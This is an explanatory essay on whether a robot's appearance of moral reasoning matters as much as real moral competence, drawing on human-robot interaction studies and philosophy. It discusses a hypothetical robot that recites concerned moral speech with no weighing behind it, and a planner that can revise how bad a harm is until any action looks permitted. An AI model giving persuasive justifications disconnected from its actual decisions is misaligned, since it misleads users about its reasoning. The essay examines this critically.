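# Robots that show moral reasoning: does the appearance matter as much as the competence?

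## What moral competence and the appearance of it mean for a robot

A social robot is one that interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression. *Perceived Moral Agency of Non-Moral Entities* (2023), a position paper from a conference on human-robot interaction, notes that such robots increasingly work in health care and other settings where a mistake can hurt someone. There they receive requests with a moral side, such as to keep a secret, report a fall or respect someone's wish for solitude. Engineers can try to build a robot that handles such requests well and for good reasons, or they can build one that only sounds as if it does, which may be much easier.

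Philosophers and roboticists disagree about how much the appearance of moral reasoning is worth by itself. Some argue that human moral life already depends on appearances, so a robot that keeps them up has done what people ask of anyone. Others consider showing one's reasons to be one of several parts of moral competence. Still others regard the appearance as deception when no moral competence underlies it.

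Part of the disagreement is about words. Moral competence here means the capacity to judge and act well because of the morally relevant considerations, rather than by luck or imitation. Moral performance means only producing morally acceptable words or actions, by whatever process. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) draws this distinction for the systems behind today's chatbots. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

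May uses lying to one's spouse to illustrate what "morally relevant" means. Such a lie is usually wrong, but usually not when it protects a surprise party. Whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no moral difference. A competent agent's verdict should therefore depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on the day it is told.

Other definitions are stricter or looser than this one. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) requires a system to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and to constrain its behaviour accordingly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Lazar is an author of both papers, so the difference is probably one of phrasing. The difference still matters for robots, because a machine with one fixed rule against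 false statements acts in accordance with a principle without understanding it.

### Four robots and one request

In a hypothetical case, a man in his seventies lives alone with a home-care robot that reminds him to take his heart medicine and can message his daughter. One evening he tells it that he has skipped the tablets for several days and asks it not to tell her. He is an adult and his health is his own business, but going without these tablets could kill him. People may disagree about the right answer, but this example assumes that a good one is to refuse to promise secrecy, urge him to call his doctor, and involve his daughter only if he keeps skipping doses. Four different robots might face this request.

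- Candid weighs his privacy against the danger. Its software estimates how much harm the missed doses could do and how much a disclosure would cost him, and the balance settles what the robot does. It also tells him so: it would rather not go behind his back, but it cannot promise silence about something that could put him in hospital.
- Terse does the same weighing and arrives at the same decision. It answers "request declined".
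- Fluent gives Candid's speech almost word for word. Its software reproduces phrases about privacy and concern because such phrases usually follow requests like this one. Nothing in it compares the two considerations.
- Plain neither weighs nor talks. It sends the daughter a list of missed doses every Sunday, because the manufacturer set it up that way, and the man's request has no effect on it.

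A display of moral reasoning is anything a robot says or does that leads people to think it has weighed right and wrong. Only Candid and Fluent produce one, and only Candid and Terse are morally competent. The four robots may not differ in moral performance on this evening, because even Plain does acceptably if the Sunday list reaches the daughter before her father comes to harm.

The robots respond differently when the facts change. Suppose the doctor stopped the tablets yesterday, and the man wants to give his daughter the news himself. Candid and Terse drop their objection. Fluent may repeat its worried speech in response to the words "heart medicine" and "don't tell her". If the man had claimed he was keeping quiet because of a surprise, Fluent's matching might have produced a cheerful yes. Real language models show a comparable weakness. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper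 by May and his co-authors cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. Robots like Fluent are hard to catch in practice, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

Terse is fully competent by the definition above. Some researchers, however, count explaining oneself to others as a component of moral competence, so by their standard Terse is not fully competent.

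Perceived moral agency is the degree to which people see a machine as able to tell right from wrong and act on it, whether or not it can. The man might think that Fluent has a conscience and that Terse is something like a vending machine, and he would be wrong about both. *Perceived Moral Agency of Non-Moral Entities* distinguishes this perception from moral agency itself, and treats the perception as the timely concern because researchers know relatively little about how people form it.

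### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known scheme for sorting machines by ethical capacity comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. He published it in 2006 and restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor describes an ethical impact agent as anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the available funds and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

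Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for robot ethics because, he wrote, they would act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. He thought people could build one without first settling whether machines can be conscious, since a chess computer plays well without consciousness. In his view, the machine only has to get the necessary information and process it acceptably.

Three of the invented robots fit the scheme easily. Plain is a useful implicit agent, while Candid and Terse are explicit agents. Terse has a real counterpart, a laboratory robot that Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, discussed in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). His robot simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses among them using hard-coded rules for minimising harm. Winfield called it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot justify its choice afterwards,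 but he still classed it as an explicit agent because it models and evaluates consequences before it acts.

Fluent fits Moor's categories badly, partly because of how he words them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) writes that an explicit agent will have "or at least act as if it had" general principles that it adjusts to the situation. He adds that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. By that wording, Fluent qualifies as an explicit agent as long as its phrases happen to suit the facts. The 2009 version drops the "as if" from that sentence, which rules Fluent out.

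His test for competence, though, is the same in both versions. Because people disagree about ethics, comparing a robot's decisions with human ones settles little, so Moor proposed asking the robot to justify its decisions. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would establish inductively that it was competent in that area. Fluent would do well on this test and Terse would fail it. The proposal was more plausible in 2007 than it is now, when a language model can produce a persuasive justification for almost anything. The test also judges machines by what they say, although Moor's scheme classifies them by how they reach decisions.

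Moor also distinguished being competent to make a decision from being permitted to make it. A robot might be fully able to choose someone's next meal, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. Similarly, even if Candid weighs the considerations about the man's tablets well, it doesn't follow that Candid should make the decision.

Some critics, such as Wandmacher (2016) in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argue that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. He may be right, and the man in the kitchen would probably react to the robot in much the same way.

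### Why moral perception comes unbidden

People treated machines as social partners long before any machine talked about ethics. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University reported an experiment that became the founding evidence for the "computers are social actors" theory. According to the theory, people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, even though they know computers have no feelings. The experiment used the politeness rule that people give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did.

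Students went through 20 facts about American culture with a desktop computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then scored their answers and praised its own teaching. One group rated the computer's performance on that same computer, and another group did so on an identical one in a different room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Students who answered on the same computer rated its performance 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for those who answered in the other room, according to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

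Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. Human brains developed in a world where only living things, and mostly other humans, behaved socially, so social cues set off social reactions automatically, whether or not people believe the computer is like a person. Nass later listed cues that he expected to strengthen the reaction, including language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion, apparent attention to the user and a role that humans traditionally fill. A talking home-care robot has most of them. If the explanation is right, the man can feel snubbed by Terse without any theory about robot minds, and people will judge a robot even if its manufacturer gave no thought to moral display. However, extending the results from manners to morals is an inference, because nobody asked the students whether they would blame the computer or confide in it.

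The finding is also less secure than its fame suggests. The original study had ten people in each group. When Heyselaar repeated it with 132 participants and a modern desktop computer, both groups gave an average of 5.7. She notes that her participants may have assumed the two computers shared data through the cloud, and so may have been polite in both rooms. But she favors the explanation that the effect holds only for technology that is still new to people. She cites robot tutors, from which children at first learned more than from traditional teaching, though the advantage shrank after three weeks.

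Robots may already be losing their novelty. *One size fits all?* (2026) applied to robots a task that psychologists use to measure small acts of consideration between people, and found that participants treated robots less considerately than they treat people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts that the replication failed but predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and send richer social cues. This prediction has not yet been confirmed. The safest reading is that people readily respond socially to machines without deciding to, at least while the machines are new or the cues are strong. A volunteer's feelings after twenty minutes in a laboratory may not show how the man will feel about his robot in its third year.

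### What appearance might matter for

Whether the appearance of moral reasoning matters as much as the competence depends on what they matter for. At least four things are at stake, and the answer can differ between them.

Acceptance and trust concern whether the man keeps the robot switched on, tells it the truth about his tablets and believes that it means well. Researchers distinguish moral trust, the belief that an agent is honest, ethical and well-meaning, from performance trust, the belief that it is capable and reliable. The claim that appearance matters as much as competence is most likely to hold here, since the man can respond only to what he sees and hears. Fluent should get as much moral trust from him as Candid does until Fluent makes a mistake, and Terse may get less than it deserves.

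A robot may also influence what people think is right. A household robot that treats keeping a secret as a serious matter, rather than cheerfully agreeing to keep every one, may lead its user to take confidences more seriously. This influence comes through the robot's words and conduct, so in the short term it depends mostly on whether the robot appears morally competent. Over months, though, what the robot says has to keep fitting the facts, and it is hard to see how it could if the robot cannot tell which facts matter.

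Blame and responsibility are harder to assess, because whom people blame and whom they ought to blame can differ. Suppose the man collapses. His daughter may well feel betrayed by Fluent because it spoke so warmly about his welfare, whereas she would not feel betrayed by a list of missed doses. Her reaction does not settle who ought to answer for the collapse. Moor held that robots that are not full ethical agents could be causally responsible for what they do, in the sense that people would repair or reprogram them. If that is the only responsibility a robot can have, a moving speech does not make it more responsible, even if it changes whom the daughter is angry with.

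Last, the man's safety depends primarily on the robot's decisions, which a good speech doesn't improve. On the first evening Terse protects him about as well as Candid, and Plain may protect him better than Fluent. But appearance can affect his safety indirectly. He may stop mentioning the doses he skips if all he hears is "request declined", and Terse then has less information for its next decision. If Fluent has charmed him, he may tell it everything and do whatever it suggests.

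## How robots are made to show ethical understanding

Candid and Fluent give the man almost the same speech, but only Candid's words report the considerations that settled its decision. Fluent would say the same words whatever its software went on to do about the tablets. A display of moral reasoning is tied to the decision process if the process that selects the robot's action also determines what the robot says about it. A display is scripted if someone fixed the words in advance, or a separate part of the software produces them, so that the decision has no influence on them.

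An engineer can test whether a robot's display of moral reasoning is tied to its decisions or scripted separately by changing something the decisions depend on. Suppose the engineer deletes stealing from the robot's list of forbidden actions. If the display is tied to the decisions, the robot will steal when told to and stop objecting. If the display is scripted, the robot may steal while explaining that stealing is wrong.

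A tied display can still be poor, since a robot may accurately report a foolish rule. A scripted display can also be accurate. Plain's manufacturer knows what Plain does, so it could record the sentence "I send your daughter a list every Sunday" and the sentence would be true.

Most research robots that display moral reasoning run on hand-written rules, so an engineer can usually trace a sentence to the rule that produced it. Participants in the user studies couldn't do this. They mostly watched videos or heard fixed lines, because the researchers wanted everyone to see the same robot behavior. Their reactions are evidence of how people respond to a robot's words, and would probably have been the same if the robot had done no moral reasoning.

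### Questions that imply consent

In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams describe a robot that is told to "break her phone" and knows of two women with phones. It replies, "Should I break Shauna's phone or Leah's phone?" Jackson and Williams point out that a robot can ask this even if its software would never let it break a phone.

Jackson and Williams study DIARC, a robot control system that can check commands morally and ask what a speaker means. Because of the order in which its components run, the older version asks for clarification before it does any moral reasoning. One component turns speech into text, and another turns the text into a logical formula. A third works out whether a question like "Can you get the ball?" is really a request, and a fourth matches each phrase to an object or person. The command reaches the component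 that looks for forbidden actions only when every phrase has a single match. If "her phone" has two matches, the older version immediately asks which one the speaker means.

People hear consent in the question because they assume the robot needs the answer. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) bases this explanation on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers ask only for information that is relevant and that they need. Someone who would refuse to break any phone has no need to know which one. A later refusal doesn't fully repair the impression, because a robot that declines to break Shauna's phone may still seem willing to break Leah's.

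Candid could make the same mistake. If the man had two daughters and said "don't tell my daughter", and Candid automatically asked "Do you mean Anna or Ruth?", the question would suggest that it was ready to keep the secret from one of them. Its defect would be the reverse of Fluent's, because it would act acceptably but sound as if it might not.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams tested how such a question affects the people who hear it, using an online experiment with 58 Americans. Everyone first watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, told a person in a laboratory that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. They then rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they believed Pepper would think it. In a second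 video, the person asked Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, with half the participants seeing each version. In both, Pepper asked whether to do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then gave the two ratings again.

Before the second video, people thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on average on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. Afterwards, those who had heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over had moved towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than the others, a large effect. This happened on both questions. They thought the robot more willing to do damage and, more surprisingly, had become more tolerant of the damage themselves. Jackson and Williams report a Bayes factor above 300 for each shift, meaning the data were over 300 times more probable if the effect existed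 than if it did not. Earlier experiments in which people only read such dialogues had given similar results.

It is less clear that Pepper's question caused the second shift. The two groups heard different requests from the human as well as different questions from the robot, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request could have caused the shift. People may also have concluded that the computers were worthless, or that whoever built the robot had a good reason for letting it knock things over. If so, they changed their minds about the facts, and the norm against destroying other people's equipment was as strong as before. The experiment also did not compare Pepper with a human assistant who asks the same question.

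The 2020 paper revises the software to make the moral check before the robot asks a clarifying question. When a command has several possible meanings, the software simulates carrying out each one in turn, using a new temporary copy of the robot's model of the world each time. If the simulation runs into a forbidden action, a forbidden state or something the robot can't do, the software stores the reason. The robot's reply then depends on how many meanings are left.

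- If several are left, the robot asks about those and mentions no others. Told to get the notebook when there is a red one and a green one, it asks which.
- If one is left, the robot announces that it assumes this one and starts. Told to get the vase, it goes for the plastic one and adds that it can't get the fragile one "because it requires a forbidden state".
- If none is left, the robot gives the stored reason for each. Told to destroy the notebook, it answers that it can destroy neither, because destroying is a forbidden action.

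Jackson and Williams tested the last case on 80 people. They watched a video in which an office worker, alone with Pepper, decides he or she deserves a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. Half saw Pepper ask whether to steal the green one or the red one. The rest saw it reply "I cannot steal the green cash box because 'steal' is forbidden action", and say the same about the red one. People found the refusing robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate, and they were much surer that it regarded the theft as impermissible. They also rated the theft itself as less permissible, but the evidence for this was weaker. The Bayes factor was 19, compared with almost 13,000 for their view of the robot's opinion.

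Both groups in this experiment heard the same request and only the robot's reply differed, which removes the main doubt about the earlier experiment. The results don't show whether the robot's refusal strengthened the norm or its question weakened it, because nobody rated the theft beforehand and no group saw the request without a reply.

The refusal is a tied display in a strict sense, because the software assembles the sentence from the reasons its own simulation returned. But those reasons are thin. Stealing is on the robot's list of forbidden actions, but nothing in the robot represents why stealing is wrong, such as that someone would lose the money. The software also words its refusal the same way when the robot doesn't know how to do something. Jackson and Williams consider a list of forbidden actions too crude for life among people, and were working on norms that vary with the robot's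 role, such as waiter or babysitter. The method also struggles with vague commands. "Take the thing to the place" might have hundreds of meanings in a cluttered house, too many to simulate and far too many to recite.

### Matching the bluntness of a refusal to the request

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) divide the problem of refusing into when a robot should refuse and how. The sentence about the cash box settles only the first question, because its wording would be the same however serious or trivial the request.

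*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) proposes that the worse a request is, the more bluntly a robot should refuse it. The paper draws on politeness theory, which holds that people have a public self-image, or "face", that they want others to respect. Refusing a request on moral grounds threatens face because it expresses disapproval of what the person wanted. A robot that scolds someone over a trifle will seem rude, while one that gently declines to do something terrible may seem to find it nearly acceptable.

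Their experiment used videos in which Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other makes an improper request, asking Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responds with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a blunt objection ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each of the 58 participants saw all four combinations of request and reply, in varying order, and rated the robot and the request after each.

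People judged the blunt reply too harsh when the student had only wanted a hint, and the mild reply not harsh enough when the student had wanted to look in the wallet. Jackson and Williams also report that the robot became less likeable when it gave the blunt reply to the request for a hint.

The evidence is much stronger for the harshness result than for the likeability result. Jackson and colleagues compared statistical models that did and didn't include the request and the reply as causes of each rating. The model with both outperformed the model with neither by a factor of nearly 19 billion for harshness, but only about ten for likeability. A model in which bluntness lowers likeability equally after either request also did slightly better than one in which the drop depends on the request. So people may prefer a mild robot whatever it is asked to do. If so, a designer who wanted Pepper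 to be liked would always choose the mild reply, even for the wallet request, where people thought it too soft.

The tone also made no detectable difference to how wrong people thought the requests were. The best model of the severity and permissibility ratings included only the request as a predictor. Jackson and colleagues had expected blunter replies to make compliance seem less permissible. Perhaps both replies conveyed disapproval well enough, or people who had already rated the wallet request tried to be consistent when they rated it again. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a robot can teach norms by scolding.

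The researchers wrote both of Pepper's replies and filmed them, so the robot computed nothing in this study. They hoped the results would guide later software. DIARC's moral check would not be enough to tie the tone to the decision, because it only sorts actions into forbidden and not forbidden. A robot that chose for itself to scold over the wallet and be gentle about the hint would need a way to work out which is worse. If it did so reliably across new cases, its tone would be some evidence of moral competence, unlike Pepper's tone in the videos.

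### A robot that thinks aloud

Researchers at the University of Palermo had a robot talk to itself aloud while it decides, so that people can follow its reasoning. They call this inner speech, though in humans inner speech is silent. In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) built it into the robot Pepper with ACT-R, a software framework that cognitive scientists use to model human thinking. They had Pepper set a table with a human partner according to fixed rules of etiquette.

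In one trial the partner says "Place the napkin on the fork", although the napkin belongs on the plate. The robot picks out the four key words (place, napkin, on, fork) and retrieves their meanings from memory. It then says "I have to place the napkin on the fork". Its software registers this sentence much as it would one from the partner, and this triggers a rule that retrieves the next sentence, "What does the etiquette require?" The robot continues talking to itself in this way until it finds the conflict and exclaims that the position breaks the rules. It then asks the partner "Sorry, do you desire that?" If the partner says yes, the software raises the value it assigns to the action's benefit. The robot says that it prefers to follow the partner's desire and tries to put the napkin on the fork.

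Pipitone and Chella call this a little dilemma, and a misplaced napkin is a minor problem. The last step would matter more in a more serious case. If the home-care robot resolved its conflicts in the same way, the man could get it to keep his secret just by insisting.

Pipitone and Chella tested a robot in 30 trials with inner speech and 30 without, and 20 trials in each set included a conflict. The robot succeeded in 26 trials with inner speech and 18 without. Its partner reported being able to follow its decisions in 28 trials with inner speech and 12 without. When it talked, the robot took an average of 59 seconds to start an action, compared with 4 seconds when it didn't.

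These figures are weak evidence about inner speech in general. All 60 trials involved the same participant, and the definition of success favoured the talking robot. A trial was supposed to fail if the robot broke the rules, yet the trial in which the talking robot discussed the napkin and then agreed to put it on the fork counted as a success. When the silent robot received the same request, the trial counted as a failure whether it refused or complied. The talking robot could also ask its partner what to do, which the silent one could not. A silent robot that could ask "Are you sure?" might have done almost as well as the talking one without any monologue.

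In this version, what the robot says is tied to how it chooses its actions. The designers put the sentences into its memory beforehand, but the rules that retrieve them also lead to the action, and each spoken sentence feeds into the next step. Without the rule about napkins, the robot would not protest or ask.

In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) of the Palermo group then tested whether inner speech makes people trust a robot. They replaced the robot's network of concepts with a script so that all participants would hear the same lines in the same situation. The script numbered each action a participant could take on a tablet showing a virtual table, matched each number to a sentence, and linked each sentence to the next. If a participant named Bill asked for the knife on the wrong side of the plate, the robot recited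 a scripted line saying that Bill either didn't know the rule or "wants to test me". Special voice effects and rainbow-coloured lights marked such lines as thoughts.

The 51 participants, most of them students, rated their trust in the robot on a 100-point scale before and after working with it. Trust rose by 8.9 points among those who heard its inner speech and by 8.6 among those who heard only ordinary speech, so inner speech added almost nothing. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot for the first time may have hidden any difference, and that people had nothing to lose by trusting it to help set a virtual table.

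Inner speech changed how alive and how intelligent the robot seemed. On five-point scales, its animacy rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 with inner speech and barely changed without it. Its intelligence rating rose from 3.9 to 4.2 with inner speech and fell slightly without it. Ratings of likeability, safety and human-likeness showed no reliable difference between the groups. The two positive results are tentative, because differences that large would turn up by chance about 2 and 4 per cent of the time, and the researchers compared the groups on six scales. Many people had also dropped out of the group without inner speech, which left 18 there and 33 in the other. If the effect on perceived intelligence is real, a phrase book was enough to produce it.

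Researchers in Palermo more recently tested whether hearing a robot's inner speech can improve people's practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to judge well in a particular situation. In *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025), including Chella and the philosopher John Sullins, had people play a virtual game in which they cared for a suffering person alongside a robot. According to a summary for general readers, *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, the game takes place before an important lunch at a nursing home. The participant sets the table for a resident with Alzheimer's disease while the robot sets it for another diner. One group heard the robot's inner speech and the other worked with an ordinary robot.

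According to the summary, questionnaire answers showed that people who had heard the inner speech were more aware of the resident's needs and more empathetic, even if they had never cared for anyone. Pipitone and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The questionnaire recorded what people said after one game, which may differ from how they would treat a confused relative at dinner. The summary also includes the claim that people tend to trust a robot more when they can hear its reasoning, but the 2023 experiment did not find this effect.

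In this study, the wisdom is meant to come from the human. The robot's monologue could remind people to think about a diner with dementia whether the robot had worked anything out or was reciting. This makes the study a rather favourable case for the importance of appearance, at least as long as the reminder suits the situation.

A wise robot would take much more work to build. In *Artificial consciousness*, the goal is an agent with artificial phronesis, which would follow no single ethical theory. It would have to understand what is at stake in unfamiliar situations, improvise, and revise its behaviour afterwards. In *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) propose inner speech as a way to achieve this. The robot would use its own commentary to refine its later judgments. Pepper could not learn this way in 2021 because its designers had fixed everything it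 knew.

### Planners that voice a principle

Felix Lindner and his colleagues at the University of Freiburg built Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head that can move its eyes and jaw. It works out verdicts under named ethical theories and can then talk about them. Because Immanuel has no body, its software works out what someone in a story may do and has no effect on what Immanuel does. For this robot, a tied display means that the words come from the verdict.

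Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, use three stories.

- A household robot is supposed to get a sick old man, Mr Smith, to exercise, and considers telling him the lie that its employer will fire it if he doesn't.
- A robot babysitter looks after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film for over-twelves that all the other children have seen, although the parent has forbidden it.
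- A robot in a coal mine can divert a runaway train that will otherwise kill four miners, but the train will then kill one miner on the side track.

The software judges Mr Smith's case using a small model of it. The model tracks whether he is motivated and whether he is healthy, and both start out false. Lying makes him motivated, and if he is motivated, he becomes healthy one step later. The modeller assigns values of −1 to lying, +3 to him being healthy, −3 to him being unhealthy and 0 to his motivation either way. The robot has two possible plans, to lie or to do nothing.

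The three principles each test a plan differently. The deontological principle permits a plan if no action in it has a negative value. Lying has the value −1, so this principle forbids the lie and permits doing nothing. The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable outcome is better than the one it leads to. The lie leads to an outcome worth +3 and doing nothing leads to −3, so it permits only the lie. A principle inspired by Isaac Asimov's stories about robots permits a plan if no other plan would have avoided any of the bad facts it ends with. Doing nothing leaves Mr Smith unhealthy when a lie would have prevented this, so this principle too permits only the lie. For the three stories, the principles permit the following:

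| Story | Deontological | Utilitarian | Asimov-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith | telling the truth | lying | lying |
| The child's film | refusing to show it | showing it | showing it |
| The mine train | diverting it or not | diverting it | neither |

The results in the table depend heavily on the modeller's inputs. The deontological principle permits diverting the train only because the modeller didn't class this as murder, and the utilitarian one recommends lying to Mr Smith only because the modeller left out any later loss of trust. The planner does the arithmetic correctly, but a person has already decided how bad a lie is compared with poor health. By the definition of moral competence used here, the planner responds to morally relevant considerations only as far as someone has entered them.

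After reaching a verdict, the software composes a reply. If its principle permits one of the plans, the robot can say that it would carry out this plan because it is morally permissible. If the principle permits none, the robot can give the fatalistic answer that any plan will do because all are wrong, or it can look for a creative solution by altering the model until a plan is permissible. For Mr Smith, Lindner and colleagues add an action with the value 0, in which the robot reminds him how good life is with his grandchildren. This motivates him just as well as the lie.

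Other permitted alterations include slowing down the train to allow time for a rescue, and changing the values, so that the robot explains that some bad consequence "is actually not as bad". Changing the values seems dangerous. A robot that may revise how bad it rates a harm whenever its principle forbids every option can justify any action, and it would give a tidy, fluent explanation for doing so.

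In the user study, 200 people each read one of the stories and watched four videos in which Immanuel gave a utilitarian, a deontological, a fatalistic and a creative answer. The creative answer was preferred by 61 per cent for the mine train and 78 per cent for Mr Smith, but by only 30 per cent for the child's film, where about half preferred the deontological answer, to obey the parent. Earlier work had shown that people have firm opinions about the film and are unsure about the other two cases, so Lindner and colleagues suggest that creative answers appeal most when people don't know what they want. Still, for every story, including the film, the largest group found the creative robot the most appealing of the four, so some people evidently liked a robot whose solution they didn't prefer.

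The creative answers were closer to a script than the rest of the system, because a person had to model each one by hand, as Lindner and colleagues say when they discuss the system's limits. Under their procedure, the robot looks for a creative answer only if its principle permits nothing. In the table, this happens only with the Asimov-inspired principle in the mine train case. In the Mr Smith case, where the creative answer was most popular, all three principles permit something, so a robot following any of them would not have looked for a creative answer.

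Immanuel has also expressed doubt, but this doubt was not based on any calculation, because its software had no measure of certainty. Stellmach and Lindner's *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five people. In one video, Immanuel says that it would push him. In the other, it says that it "would probably, hm, push the man", and it speaks more slowly, looks away more and moves its head from side to side. The researchers chose these signs from studies of how uncertain people talk, and adjusted them by feel until the robot looked natural.

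Eighty people each watched one of two videos, and most of them would not have pushed the man. They blamed the hesitant robot slightly more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Stellmach and Lindner then excluded people who already knew about trolley problems. The remaining 53 blamed the hesitant robot clearly more, with a median of 5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.5. Choosing a subgroup after the overall result was not significant makes a chance finding more likely. The hesitation had little effect on how wrong people thought the act was, or on their ratings of the robot's warmth, competence or morality.

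The robot made the same decision in both videos, but people blamed it more when it paused a few times and said "hm". Stellmach and Lindner suggest that a robot which hesitates appears to have thought about the man's death and decided on it anyway, whereas people tend to excuse a bad act done on impulse. Another explanation is that hesitating makes a robot seem human, and people hold humans to a stricter standard about sacrificing one person to save several. A later article with the same title, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2019), reports a second experiment that favours this explanation.

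*Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, by Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, describes an earlier study in which people talked with Immanuel themselves about whether lying is permissible in a given situation. Immanuel first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant's view, and finally asked for a justification. It can defend several ethical views, so it could disagree with people on either side. Its argument might follow correctly from one of its principles, but the participant's opinion would have determined which one.

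## The view that moral practice rests on appearances

The people who watched Pepper and Immanuel knew nothing about the software and judged the robots by what they saw and heard. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) argues that people judge one another in the same way. They cannot look into each other's minds, but they blame and trust each other based on appearances, and this is enough for moral life to go on. He concludes that people may treat a robot as a moral agent to the extent that it appears to be one.

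Coeckelbergh argues against what he calls the standard account of moral responsibility. It holds that people are responsible for an action only if they chose it freely and knew right from wrong, which requires consciousness. He objects that nobody can check these conditions. Philosophers have not settled how to justify the belief that other people are conscious, which is known as the problem of other minds. A test that required direct access to mental states would exclude every robot and, strictly speaking, every human other than oneself.

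In practice, people rarely raise the question. Someone who kept wondering whether his wife was a robot would strike his friends as mad. Coeckelbergh writes that even when a court decides whether a killer was responsible, the people in court reconstruct the crime and imagine themselves in the positions of killer and victim, and nobody searches the killer's mind for free will. They judge from appearances alone and still reach verdicts that society more or less accepts.

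### Virtual agency and virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh calls responsibility "virtual" when people ascribe it to someone or something because of how that person or thing appears to them, and he uses "virtual agency" in the same way. In his view, people ascribe virtual responsibility to each other too, so the word doesn't mean "pretend".

Coeckelbergh wants to include robots in moral life without lowering the standard for moral agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed counting a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. They held that such a system could be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. Coeckelbergh keeps the human standard and asks whether the robot appears to meet it. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, but nobody experiences it as an agent,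 so in his view it has no virtual responsibility.

He requires a robot to appear free, self-conscious, rational, morally sensitive and imaginative. In 2009 he thought that no robot met this standard or was likely to soon, so people should blame designers and users when something went wrong. A home-care robot running a language model could now talk as if it had most of these qualities. Fluent would come closer to meeting the standard than Terse, although only Terse weighs the man's privacy against his safety.

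Coeckelbergh thinks some impressions are more adequate than others, such as some reconstructions of a crime, and that people should ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features an agent appears to have. But he leaves unclear what makes a reconstruction adequate. If a careful jury does better because it gets closer to what the defendant intended, then the practice aims at a fact behind the appearance. If a verdict is adequate whenever society accepts it, then so is a popular wrongful conviction. A defender could say that an adequate impression is one that survives further acquaintance. This is probably the best reading of his view, and it means that one evening with Fluent tells us very little about whether our impression of it is adequate.

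### Why a robot that only follows rules would be "psychopathic"

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), Coeckelbergh repeats an earlier warning that robots which only follow rules might be dangerous "psychopaths". A psychopath, as usually pictured, can recite moral rules but is unmoved by them. Coeckelbergh believes emotions help people notice what matters in a situation, even when no rule covers it. Plain would keep sending its Sunday list even if the man were lying on the kitchen floor in tears. Coeckelbergh's own example is the autonomous military robot, which he thinks would lack true moral capacity without emotions and so be a great moral threat.

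Current robots have no feelings, as far as anyone knows, and it's unclear how anyone could tell if one did. He therefore recommends giving robots artificial emotions that at least appear real.

This remedy doesn't obviously fit the problem. He argues that rule-following is dangerous because the robot lacks something that emotions contribute to judgement, and a robot that only appears to have emotions may still lack it. If engineers gave Plain a trembling voice without changing the Sunday list, the man would be no safer, and he might be less careful. People fear psychopaths partly because some of them imitate concern so well, and by that standard Fluent deserves the label more than Terse does.

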